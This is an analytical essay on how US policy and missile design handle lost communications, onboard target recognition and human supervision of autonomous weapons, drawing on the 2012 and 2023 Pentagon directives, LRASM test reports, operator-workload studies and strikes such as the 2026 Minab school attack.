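In 2012, the US Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the system would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack on a tank its operator had chosen, but it could not choose another to attack.

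The rule covered armed drones and the missiles they carried, but probably not a cruise missile fired from a crewed destroyer, because the paragraph containing the rule lists munitions separately from platforms. It was one of the conditions for using the ordinary approval process, and a weapon that did not meet those conditions could still go to senior officials for approval. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through that senior review.

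The 2023 version of the directive omits the sentence. In its place, the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system."

No official appears to have publicly explained the omission. Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change" and said one aim was clearer language, Breaking Defense reported. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon news story carried by ASDNews, attributes the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment.

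An unnamed official explained some other edits at a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended. The official said the Pentagon had removed a phrase about "loss of control" partly because people kept asking how "control" differed from "judgment," and had deliberately replaced the word "unmanned." In its comparison of the two versions, Human Rights Watch criticizes several smaller changes but does not mention the sentence on lost communications.

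The drafters may have omitted the sentence because they thought it redundant. A weapon meant to select new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and Scharre reads the replacement wording as clarifying that any weapon with such a mode needs review. This would explain the omission without a change of policy, but it is an inference.

Several of the remaining rules cover lost contact. A missile that has lost contact must still end its attack if it exceeds its limits on time or area, but it may continue if it stays within them. The 2023 text also counts degraded communications as a cause of failure, so designers must keep the resulting unintended attacks to acceptable levels. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons meet these standards, whereas the 2012 text required measures that would "ensure" it. Scharre calls the new wording softer.

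| What the weapon does after losing contact | 2012 text, for weapons on unmanned platforms | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to a target an operator selected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selects new targets, as the military intends | Senior review | Senior review |
| Could select new targets, but only doctrine forbids it | Breaks the design rule | Semi-autonomous |
| Selects a new target because of a fault | Breaks the design rule | A failure that designers must keep to acceptable levels |

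The most important difference is in the third case. The old rule governed how engineers built the weapon, while the new text relies more on how the military intends to use it. Doctrine can prohibit an operator from letting a weapon choose its own targets, but the operator cannot enforce that after losing contact with it.

The update also loosened a safeguard for defensive weapons that choose targets under an operator's supervision. According to Scharre, the old directive required people to be at the same location as such weapons so they could shut down a malfunctioning one by hand. The 2023 text allows remote operation without senior review, including on uncrewed vehicles. Operators must still be able to stop a weapon when it fails, and "failure" includes degraded communications. It is unclear how a distant operator could stop it if the only link was down.

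The update that President Trump ordered in 2026 could restore the old rule or weaken the remaining ones. On June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that limits people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks (Gallego 2026). *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that instead of relying on definitions, the Pentagon should hardcode human control, as the 2012 sentence did to a modest extent.

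### What combat shows

Most of the combat evidence comes from drones with much shorter ranges than cruise missiles. Outsiders can often establish that a drone hit something, and wreckage may show what sensors and software it carried, but they can rarely establish when it lost contact or which target, if any, its operator had selected by then. Without those facts, it is hard to tell a drone that continued to its operator's target from one that found a target by itself.

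Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target that an operator had selected even if the data connection failed. Operators otherwise flew the weapon themselves until the final dive. This reported capability does not establish how often the weapon finished an attack without contact.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone then lost its radio signal, it could adjust its flight path by itself, and its software could identify and prioritize targets. That probably counts as semi-autonomous under the US directive, because operators had selected the groups. The public account does not include how many drones lost contact or whether any of them then changed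 targets. Parked aircraft are an easy case for this default, because they are unlikely to move in the last moments of an attack.

Russia's V2U loitering munition may go further. Just Security writes that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It can operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. The deployment and the onboard equipment are better established than the claim that the V2U has selected its own targets in combat. Ukrainian intelligence has good access to crashed Russian drones, but it works for one side in the war, and a drone's software can reveal its capabilities without revealing what it did on a particular flight.

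CSIS seems to contradict itself on the V2U drone. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems." Both statements could be true if they use different standards. CSIS's standard for true autonomy includes planning a route, navigating without GPS, and choosing how to strike. The US directive requires none of these, so a drone could meet its definition but not CSIS's.

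The evidence on the Kargu-2 in Libya is weaker. Analysts who called the drone fully autonomous relied on the reported lack of a data connection, which fits at least two explanations. An operator might have selected a vehicle before contact ended, or the drone might have searched for one on its own. It is unclear from public accounts which happened, or whether both did.

There is much less evidence about lost links for long-range weapons, partly because many of them have no data link. In October 2025, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to CSIS. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew loads before launch. Jamming data links does not affect it, but disrupting its satellite navigation may send it off course. A cruise missile that compares camera images with stored pictures of its target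 area can correct for this, and like the Shahed, it does not choose its target. Well-documented cases of a cruise missile losing its link in combat are hard to find, so claims about how such missiles behave afterward are based mostly on their design and on tests.

### Whether jamming pushes militaries toward autonomy

Many analysts expect jamming to make weapons more autonomous. CSIS calls the link to an operator the "one critical weakness" that today's uncrewed systems share. If electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of these systems crash or drift off course. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that autonomous weapons are "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. According to the article, human responsibility lies in the decision to authorize force before a weapon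 is deployed.

The argument is strong for letting a weapon steer itself and much weaker for letting it choose targets. A drone whose operator steers it by radio needs to steer itself if the radio fails, and the Switchblade 600 and the Spiderweb drones could both do so without having to choose a new target. If the target is a bridge or a parked bomber, a weapon that loses its link can continue to the target a person selected. The pressure to let weapons choose is greatest when targets move, because an old position soon becomes useless.

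Militaries want autonomy to reduce staffing as well as to cope with jamming. CSIS estimates that a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people for a single small drone, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, 1,000 drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. A military with perfect radios would still want software to take over some of that work, so the spread of autonomy in Ukraine is not good evidence of what jamming alone would cause.

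The main alternative is a link that is harder to break. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones on fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, so their operators can keep control until impact. No cable can follow a cruise missile for 800 km, but the US Navy's current Tomahawk overhaul includes new data-link radios and protection against jamming. This suggests that the Navy still considers contact with its missiles worth paying for, even though they can already reach their targets without it.

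A missile chasing a ship may need only one late position update, so a sturdier link does not have to work throughout the flight. If a controller makes three independent attempts in the last ten minutes, each with a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 78 percent. But if the enemy is jamming the area around the ship, all three may fail for the same reason, and that chance could be as low as 40 percent.

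Even a good link will sometimes fail, so a missile that attacks moving targets also needs a default for when it does. A military that wants people to choose every target can have the missile search only the small area where the chosen ship must still be, and end the attack once that area grows too large. With a limit of 64 square kilometers, this missile would end the attack whenever its last update was more than five minutes old. Commanders would lose some attacks that a missile searching on its own might have completed. How many they will accept losing depends on how much they trust the missile to tell one ship from another.

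## When homing on a target becomes choosing one

A missile that has lost its link can stay on the ship the launch crew chose only if its software can distinguish that ship from others nearby. The same software could let the missile attack one of the others. Onboard AI can therefore help a missile follow a person's choice more closely or take over part of that choice. The outcome depends mainly on what people load into the missile before launch and on what it does when the chosen target is missing.

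### Five things a missile's software may do

Matching terrain fixes the missile's position and involves no target.

Tracking keeps the missile pointed at something it has already locked onto. In each new radar or camera frame, the software searches near the last position for the same echo or the same patch of the image. If a truck drives in front of the target, the lock may jump to the truck. This is a fault, because the software was not programmed to prefer the truck.

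Recognition is harder because the missile arrives without a lock on its target. It carries a description of one target, such as the outline of a bridge or the length and masts of a ship, and searches the scene for a match. If nothing matches well enough, a missile that can only do this has no target to attack.

When several objects match, the software chooses one by scoring them, perhaps by size or by distance from the expected position, and steers the missile toward the one with the highest score. The software does the most when the missile has to search for a target. In that case, people supply an area, a time limit and a type of target, and the missile attacks an object of that type if it finds one.

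| Function | What people supply | What the software works out | Category under US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching terrain | A route and maps | The missile's position | Semi-autonomous |
| Tracking | A lock on one object | Where that object is now | Semi-autonomous |
| Recognizing | A description of one chosen target | Which object in view is the target | Semi-autonomous |
| Picking | Several possible targets | Which one to hit | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected them all as a specific group, otherwise autonomous |
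| Searching | A type of target and an area | Whether a target is there, and which object it is | Autonomous |

### Where selection begins

Under the US definition, a missile selects targets when it picks among objects that an operator has not already selected. Suppose an operator selects a flotilla of four warships. A missile that picks one of the four is only ranking selected targets, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If a fifth warship joins them and the software can pick that one too, the missile can now select a target itself.

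Some of the disagreement among analysts comes from the word "identify." The Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement," but it also lists identifying "potential targets" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. A missile that labels three ships and reports them to an operator has identified potential targets. If it instead dives at one of them, it may have selected that ship or may have confirmed a choice the operator made before launch, and an observer watching the dive could not tell which.

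One test for telling the two cases apart is what the missile does if the chosen ship has left and a similar one has taken its place. A missile that recognizes its target should end the attack, while a missile that searches for a type of ship will hit the new ship. This test resembles a condition that *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. By that condition, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian only if the soldier would have believed otherwise had the person not been one.

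Older missiles do badly on this check. A Harpoon with a simple radar seeker would probably hit the newcomer, because it has little ability to distinguish ships of similar size. US policy still treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if its crew plans the shot so that no other ship should be in the area its seeker searches. Better recognition software would make the Harpoon more likely to hit the ship its crew chose, so adding AI to a missile can reduce its role in selecting the target.

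BAE Systems, which makes missile seekers, argues that fully autonomous engagement makes sense because terminal homing takes seconds and human decisions are too slow for it. This is a good argument for letting a missile track a target by itself, but a weak one for letting it pick the target, since a person could have done that an hour earlier.

Software can also break off an attack. Devitt compares the Tomahawk to an arrow with stabilizers that keep it on the archer's aim, because it follows human intent even though nobody controls it in flight. Devitt then imagines that a child walks into the targeted building and the weapon breaks off by itself, and writes that this "seems just." Under the US definition, breaking off does not count as selecting a target. A harder case in the same chapter is a weapon that calculates which corner of the building to hit to cause less harm. The target is still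 the building, but the software has made a judgment about civilian harm for which people are legally responsible.

### Harpy, Brimstone, the Naval Strike Missile and LRASM

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches for a type of target, enemy radars. It picks up signals with a radio receiver and compares them with stored radar signatures, without using images or machine learning. Just Security dates the capability to the early 1990s and calls the weapon "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. Radar signals are distinctive, so Harpy is less likely to confuse a radar with something else, but it can't tell from the signal who is near the antenna.

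Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile in service since 2005, has a short range but shows how one seeker can serve several functions. In its original mode, the crew fires it toward a group of vehicles, and the missile compares their radar echoes with stored signatures to separate tanks from cars and buses. The missile is picking among selected targets if the crew has seen a particular column of tanks, but searching for a type if the crew only expects to find tanks somewhere in the area. The Royal Air Force later added a laser mode for tracking, in which a person marks one vehicle with a laser and the missile homes on the spot. This mode suited wars in which crews had to distinguish one truck from the traffic around it.

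Norway's Naval Strike Missile has an infrared camera instead of a radar seeker, so it gives off no signal near the target. Its software compares the camera's images with a stored library of ships. This naturally suits recognition, where the crew chooses a ship and the missile finds it among others. The same camera, software and library could also support searching if the crew loaded a class of ship and a wide area.

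LRASM, the American anti-ship missile, is the hardest to place. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has described how it works:

1. An aircraft launches the missile against a target ship and gives it a cue, meaning an initial estimate of where the ship is.
2. The missile flies toward the cue until its radio-frequency sensor "identifies and locates the target ship."
3. It homes on the ship until an infrared seeker can detect and track it.
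4. The infrared seeker guides the missile to a chosen point on the ship.

The last two steps are tracking. The second step could be recognizing, picking or searching, depending on how much information the cue contains. The missile recognizes its target if the cue describes one particular ship, but has to choose a target if the cue gives only a position and a class of ship.

The cue can also be imprecise. Navy Times (2021) gives the missile a published range of about 300 nautical miles (556 km) and reports that its designers meant it to locate targets with its own sensors instead of relying on outside guidance. At Tomahawk speed, the missile would take about 39 minutes to cover that distance. A ship moving at 15 meters per second could travel 35 km in that time, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 3,800 square kilometers. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM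 F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) describes the guidance as "semi-autonomous" and able to pinpoint specific targets from less precise cues. With a less precise cue, the missile has to rule out more ships by itself.

In 2014 *The New York Times* reported that, in a test the year before, an LRASM prototype stopped communicating with its operators halfway through the flight and decided which of three ships to attack. The test can be read in two ways. If the operators had given the missile a description of one ship, it recognized that ship and rejected the other two; without a description, it picked its own target. The Pentagon treats LRASM as semi-autonomous, which fits the first reading. Settling the matter would require knowing what information crews enter before launch and what the missile does when it finds only a different warship.

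| Weapon | What the sensor compares | Ordinary use | What the same hardware might also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signals | Searching | No more than its ordinary use |
| Brimstone | Radar echoes of vehicles, or a laser spot | Picking or tracking | Searching |
| Naval Strike Missile | Infrared images of ships | Recognizing | Picking or searching |
| LRASM | Radio-frequency and infrared data on ships | Recognizing, by the official account | Picking, perhaps searching |

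### What the LRASM tests found

Before the first free flight, the Navy carried LRASM's sensors on a business jet for 54 test runs. In August 2017, a B-1B bomber launched the missile off California. The Navy called this a test of the missile's ability to identify and attack a moving target at sea, according to Defense Daily, and the missile engaged its target successfully. DOT&E rated that year's limited testing "partially successful." It also reported that the radio-frequency sensor, which identifies the ship, was difficult to simulate accurately.

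DOT&E reported six more free flights in fiscal 2018, four with one missile and two with a pair. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported two hardware reliability failures in later tests on the F/A-18 fighter. By 2020 the first version was already in service on both aircraft. DOT&E concluded that its assessment had "limited operational realism" and that multiple hardware and software failures had occurred, which the Navy was still addressing.

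The Navy fielded the next version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. In March 2024, F/A-18s launched four of the missiles at one moving target. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* reports that tests that year showed the missile could hit its target under "benign" conditions, but that there was too little data to judge whether it would be effective in combat. A July 2024 test was supposed to measure the damage the missile does, but the instruments failed to collect the data. The Aviationist reported in June 2026 that LRASM 1.1 was still in initial operational testing.

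These results are evidence that the missile can find and hit a ship on a test range. They are little evidence that it can avoid attacking the wrong ship, because a missile that attacks any ship it finds will pass a test in which the target is the only ship on the range. DOT&E's reports for 2017, 2020 and 2024 do not mention whether other ships were near the target, and many details are classified.

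Even a perfect record in a handful of flights would leave much doubt. If a missile makes the right choice in *n* independent encounters, the highest error rate consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For four encounters, it is 53 percent. Showing that the error rate is below 2 percent takes about 150 encounters without a mistake. Missiles are too expensive for any military to fire 150 of them in tests, so militaries have to rely on sensors carried by aircraft and on simulation. DOT&E wrote that simulated tests of LRASM 1.1 covered more realistic conditions than the live ones. Simulated tests are only as good as their model of the sensor, which was the part that gave trouble in 2017.

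LRASM's record isn't unusual. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason it gives is a lack of operational testing before early fielding, which is also how LRASM 1.1 entered service. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would have the same office check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

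The Navy's next version, LRASM C-3, is to have a longer range, a larger library of targets and communications beyond the line of sight. The larger library would let the missile tell more kinds of ship apart. The new link could let a person confirm the missile's identification of a ship, but the published plans don't require this.

### Stored templates and learned recognition

LRASM's "threat target library" suggests that the missile stores descriptions of ships, though the public documents do not explain how its software uses them. The two broad ways to build a recognizer fail differently.

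With stored templates, engineers write down what the target looks like to the sensor. For a ship, this might be its length, the positions of its masts and its outline from a few dozen angles. The software scores how well each object matches the template and accepts any that score above a threshold. Engineers can read the rule and predict where it will fail. If the ship's crew hangs canvas over the side or puts up a false mast, the score drops, and the engineers can calculate by how much.

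With learned recognition, engineers show a neural network many thousands of labeled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly, without anyone writing the rule it uses. The network usually copes much better with odd angles, rain, smoke and ships half hidden behind others, but it may have learned something the engineers did not intend. If most of the warships in the training images were at sea and most of the ferries were in harbor, it may have learned partly to recognize harbors, and could then label a ferry in open water as a warship.

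| | Stored templates | Learned recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Poor with new angles, damage or disguise | Better, if the training images were varied enough |
| Predictability | Engineers can work out most failures from the rule | Failures can come from features nobody noticed |
| Testing | Test near the limits of each template | Test a very wide range of scenes, and repeat after retraining |
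| Adding a target | Write and check one new template | Collect images and retrain, which can change results for old targets |

The last row matters most in a war. Suppose a navy learns that the enemy has disguised its supply ships, and retrains its recognizer over a weekend. The new network may handle the disguises well but do slightly worse on fishing boats, and only new tests on fishing boats would reveal that. The US Department of Defense requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. It also requires testing of later changes to check that safety features have not degraded, and analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior." The policy sets no minimum number of scenes or hours for the new tests, so a commander in a hurry could argue for very few.

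Senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms or targets change substantially. Missiles that officials class as semi-autonomous have no equivalent requirement, even though a missile's recognizer may be the only thing that keeps it on the target its operator chose. The Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, along with a repository of failures and near misses, which would help outsiders, at least those within the government, learn from mistakes. A missile destroys its own records when it hits, so such a requirement would favor weapons that transmit what they detect before impact.

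### When almost half the detections are wrong

Even when a recognizer has a low error rate, many of its detections can be wrong, because other objects usually far outnumber targets. Suppose a recognizer detects 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of similar objects. If it searches an area with one target and 40 lookalikes, it produces on average 0.95 true detections and 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 false ones, so about 46 percent of its detections are wrong.

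In general, with one target and *N* lookalikes, the share of detections that are wrong is

**f*N* ÷ (d + f*N*)**

where d is the detection rate for true targets and f is the rate of false alarms. The seller of this recognizer could truthfully advertise 95 percent detection and 98 percent rejection. Neither figure includes *N*, which depends on where the military uses the weapon.

The share of wrong attacks differs slightly from the share of wrong detections, because a missile attacks only once and the order in which it examines objects matters. If it examines the 41 objects in random order and attacks the first one it flags, it hits the target 65 percent of the time, hits a lookalike 33 percent of the time, and flags nothing the remaining 2 percent of the time.

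If the lookalikes are spread evenly, a smaller search area excludes most of them. The search area for a moving ship depends on how old its last known position is, so the table uses the ship from earlier sections, which moves at 15 meters per second. The table also assumes that the 40 lookalikes are spread over about 1,000 square kilometers.

| Age of the ship's last position | Area to search | Lookalikes | Share of detections that are wrong | The same, with half the false alarms |
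|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1,000 sq km | 40 | 46% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 250 sq km | 10 | 17% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 64 sq km | 2.6 | 5% | 3% |

Halving the age of the position helps more than halving the rate of false alarms, because it cuts the search area to a quarter. With a 20-minute-old position, the recognizer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13 percent, a fifteenth of its present rate, to do as well as it does with a five-minute-old one. A single position update sent over a data link late in the flight may therefore reduce wrong attacks more than years of work on the software.

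Engineers can also raise the threshold. If stricter matching cuts detection of true targets to 80 percent and false alarms to 0.2 percent, only 9 percent of detections in the largest area are wrong, but the missile fails to detect a fifth of its true targets. Commanders will disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and a person has to decide before launch, when setting the threshold.

The figures are worse when the target isn't there. If the ship has left the largest area and 40 lookalikes remain, there is a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.98^40) that the recognizer flags at least one of them and the missile attacks something it shouldn't. In the smallest area the chance is 5 percent. These figures put numbers on the earlier substitution check, and they give planners a reason to ask how sure they are that the target is still in the area before they rely on a good recognizer.

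All of this assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. Forty fishing boats built to one design will look alike to the sensor, so a recognizer that mistakes one for a target may mistake them all. An average false-alarm rate of 2 percent could mean no false alarms in most waters and dozens off one coast. Missiles in a salvo run the same software, so firing four of them does not give four independent identifications. Devitt considers a drone that normally confirms a target in several ways, including its own camera, a human operator and outside surveillance. If the drone loses contact and only the camera remains, Devitt suggests that there may no longer be enough justification to attack and the drone may have to withdraw.

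### Planning routes and sharing targets

AI can also change a missile's route to its target. LRASM can plan routes and change course by itself, according to The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*. A missile that detects an enemy air-defense radar ahead can fly around it. This does not select a target, because the missile is still flying toward the same ship.

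A new route can still affect which ship the missile hits. A detour of 100 km adds about seven minutes at Tomahawk speed. A ship's position that would have been five minutes old on arrival is then 12 minutes old, and the search area grows from 64 to about 370 square kilometers. With lookalikes as common as in the table, wrong detections rise from about 5 percent to 24 percent. The missile may also arrive from a direction that nobody checked for civilian ships. Planners can limit both problems by setting a maximum detour and a latest time of arrival.

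Sharing targets comes closer to selection. Suppose an operator selects four ships and fires four missiles, which communicate so that each attacks a different ship. The operator selected every target, and the missiles only allocated them. If one missile then detects a fifth ship and reports it to the others, and one of them attacks it, the group has selected a target, even though the attacking missile was following a message.

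The US Air Force tried this kind of cooperation in its Golden Horde program, which used modified glide bombs. In the first test, in December 2020, an F-16 fighter dropped two of them. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the bombs communicated with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Planners had loaded rules beforehand that ranked the jammer below other targets, so the bombs jointly identified the two highest-priority targets. A faulty software load then kept the new commands from reaching their navigation systems, and both bombs hit a fallback location set by planners. In 2021, larger groups of bombs coordinated their arrival times, and a ground station sent them a new target in flight.

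The laboratory stressed that the bombs did not use AI or machine learning to decide what to strike. They chose from a fixed set of "plays" and could not break the preloaded rules. This makes their behavior easier to predict, but a weapon can follow fixed rules and still select targets, as Harpy has for decades. Whether these bombs selected targets depends on how the planners described the possible targets. If the planners listed particular objects at known positions, the bombs only ranked targets that people had already selected, but if they listed types, such as "any jammer," the bombs could pick an object that no person had ever identified.

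BAE Systems promotes target sharing as a way to overwhelm enemy defenses. Sharing can also reduce or multiply mistakes, depending on the rule for using shared detections. If a missile may attack anything another missile has flagged, one false alarm can misdirect all of them. If two missiles must flag the same object, and their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 2 percent to 0.04 percent, and under 2 percent of detections in the 40-lookalike example are wrong. If both missiles make the same mistakes because they share software and view the boats from the same side, requiring a second detection does not reduce false alarms.

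A network also makes it harder to identify which weapon selected the target. In Golden Horde, two bombs made the choice by communicating with each other. CSIS wants a wider definition of autonomous systems that includes software that directs weapons. Under that definition, a simple missile flying to coordinates would still count as part of an autonomous system if software chose the coordinates and no person approved them.

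### A formation that scatters

The rule on specific target groups has to distinguish a missile that picks among selected targets from one that searches for a type of target. A tank formation that breaks up is a good test of the rule. Just Security describes one that scatters before a swarm of drones reaches it. After 20 minutes at 20 km/h, the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometers.

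Suppose the formation had ten tanks, and another enemy unit has ten more of the same model scattered at random over those 140 square kilometers. Suppose also that the drones recognize tanks without error. They still cannot tell the two units apart, because the tanks are identical. If the drones attack whichever tanks they find first, on average half of their targets will be tanks that nobody selected.

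The chance that an area contains none of the other unit's tanks falls quickly as the formation spreads out:

| Time since the tanks began to scatter | Area they could be in | Chance that no other tank is in it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | About 1 sq km | 93% |
| 5 minutes | 9 sq km | 52% |
| 10 minutes | 35 sq km | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 140 sq km | None |

When the operator chose the formation, "the tanks at this place" described those ten tanks and probably no others. Ten minutes later, the same description has to cover a larger area, which almost certainly includes tanks from the other unit. The operator's original decision therefore no longer distinguishes the chosen formation from other tanks.

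The rule can be read in at least three ways here. On one reading, the group is the original ten tanks wherever they go. The drones may then follow them only if something has kept track of each tank, such as an aircraft that watched them scatter and can send their positions. On another reading, the group is the formation, so once the formation is gone, no group is left to attack, and the drones should end the attack or ask for new instructions. The loosest reading lets the drones attack any tank of that model inside the area the commander approved.

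The loosest reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which states that "a particular model of tank" is not a specific target group. Setting a boundary around the search area does not make a type of target a specific group. If it did, a commander could make any search semi-autonomous by setting a boundary. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's examples all use the word "particular," and the first two readings both fit that word. To keep attacking, a military needs unbroken surveillance under the first reading and a new decision under the second.

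Most real cases will be less clear. If seven tanks stay put and three drive off, the seven are probably still a specific group, and an operator could reasonably let the drones attack them where they are. If the tanks move 500 meters together, they are still the same group. A workable test is whether the description loaded into the weapon still fits the tanks the operator selected and nothing else. The weapon can check part of this itself. For example, planners could program it to attack only if it finds at least six tanks within a kilometer of each other, close to the expected position.

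The other unit's tanks are often lawful targets too, so the military loses nothing if the drones hit them. This explains why commanders may want the loosest reading. But the operator judged the risk to civilians around one formation at one place. A tank from the other unit may be parked beside a clinic in a village that nobody looked at, or its crew may be trying to surrender. The recognizer would correctly label it as a tank, but the commander might still have refused the attack.

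If the drones have a working link, an operator can take back the choice of target by looking at each tank the drones find and approving or rejecting it. If ten drones reached the area within the same minute, the operator would have about six seconds for each tank.

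## Whether operators can make good decisions during flight

A working link to a missile gives an operator control only if the operator can make good decisions under the conditions of the flight. An operator with six seconds to consider each tank can press "approve" or "reject" but can hardly judge which is right. A Tomahawk controller usually has minutes, but may be responsible for a dozen missiles and may have software recommending what to do with them.

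### Supervising up to 16 missiles

In a study published in 2007, the engineers Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain used simulated Tomahawks to test whether operators can make good decisions during flight. Each of 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles on a two-screen display. The missiles flew themselves, but when an urgent new target appeared, the operator had to choose which missile to send to it while also handling secondary tasks.

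With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three measures and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with air traffic control, where controllers do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They suggested, as a rule of thumb, that performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time.

Seventy percent of a 56-minute flight is about 39 minutes. That gives an operator almost five minutes per missile for eight missiles, but less than two and a half for 16. The careful response described earlier, in which a commander takes five minutes to check a report and decide, would use up the time available for two of the 16 missiles. One operator could still handle a large salvo if only one or two missiles needed attention, but not if the same news, such as a ceasefire, affected all of them.

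Counting only the time an operator spends working on each vehicle makes one person's capacity look too high. The usual estimate, called fan-out, is

**number of vehicles = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

where neglect time is how long a vehicle can manage alone and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. A vehicle that can fly alone for 14 minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of 15. However, vehicles also wait while the operator is busy elsewhere or has not noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including these waits cut the predicted number by up to 67 percent in a simulation of drones. In the example, that would be a fall from 15 vehicles to five. If waiting counts as part of the time each vehicle takes up, an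 average wait of two and a half minutes is enough to cause it.

Vehicles waited mostly because operators lost track of the situation. This was true even when the vehicles needed a person only for exceptions, and capacity still fell by 36 percent. Better automation did not remove the problem, because someone still had to notice the exceptions.

These experiments are better evidence about workload than about judgment. Operators in the Tomahawk study had to match missiles to targets efficiently, which is a different skill from recognizing that a target is a school. They also knew that something would happen during the session, whereas a real controller may watch many uneventful flights before one that requires a decision, which makes it harder to stay alert. But real controllers have staff to support them, and a navy can add more controllers. The figure of 16 is too specific to apply to a modern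 ship, but the finding that there can be more missiles than an operator can attend to probably still applies.

### When software recommends an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Cummings found signs of it in the same Tomahawk task when a decision aid recommended a single way to retarget the missiles. The operators made the final decision, but the recommendation gave them a reason to stop looking for alternatives.

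Cowen and Williams list long stretches without critical decisions, monotony, fatigue and boredom as causes. All four could affect an operator who watches cruise missiles for an hour. They recommend "management by consent," in which the automation acts only if a person agrees, over "management by exception," in which it acts unless a person objects. They also want displays to show the steps behind a recommendation and make the user criticize it. Cowen and Williams both work for a company that designs such systems, and their essay proposes experiments without reporting results, but the distinction between consent and exception is useful for missiles.

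A missile already on its way to an approved target is under management by exception, because it will strike if the controller does nothing. Management by consent would require planners to make it circle or turn away until someone approved the attack again. A military that calls its missiles "supervised" may therefore be using management by exception, the arrangement in which inattention has the worst consequences.

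In 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about trained targeting staff, but it suggests that a short course on AI could make an operator's judgment worse.

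At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses worried that operators may be unable to judge AI targeting recommendations in war. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) quotes the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn, who said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" and argued that the person approving a target often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. An operator who has seen it give good advice on one building may therefore have little reason to trust it on a similar one. The testimony did not include measurements of how often operators accept bad advice.

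### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. In early April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned in training to trust the software.

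These were air-defense cases. The Patriot crew thought a missile was coming toward them and that waiting might kill them, while a Tomahawk controller can take another minute to think without that danger. But someone on the Patriot crew could have held fire and instead acted on the computer's mistake.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths in war, reports that at least 157 people were killed, including 123 children.

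The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk. A verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the Iranian naval base next to the school, and no other country in the war uses that missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the site was hit by accurate guided weapons, not by stray ones whose guidance had failed.

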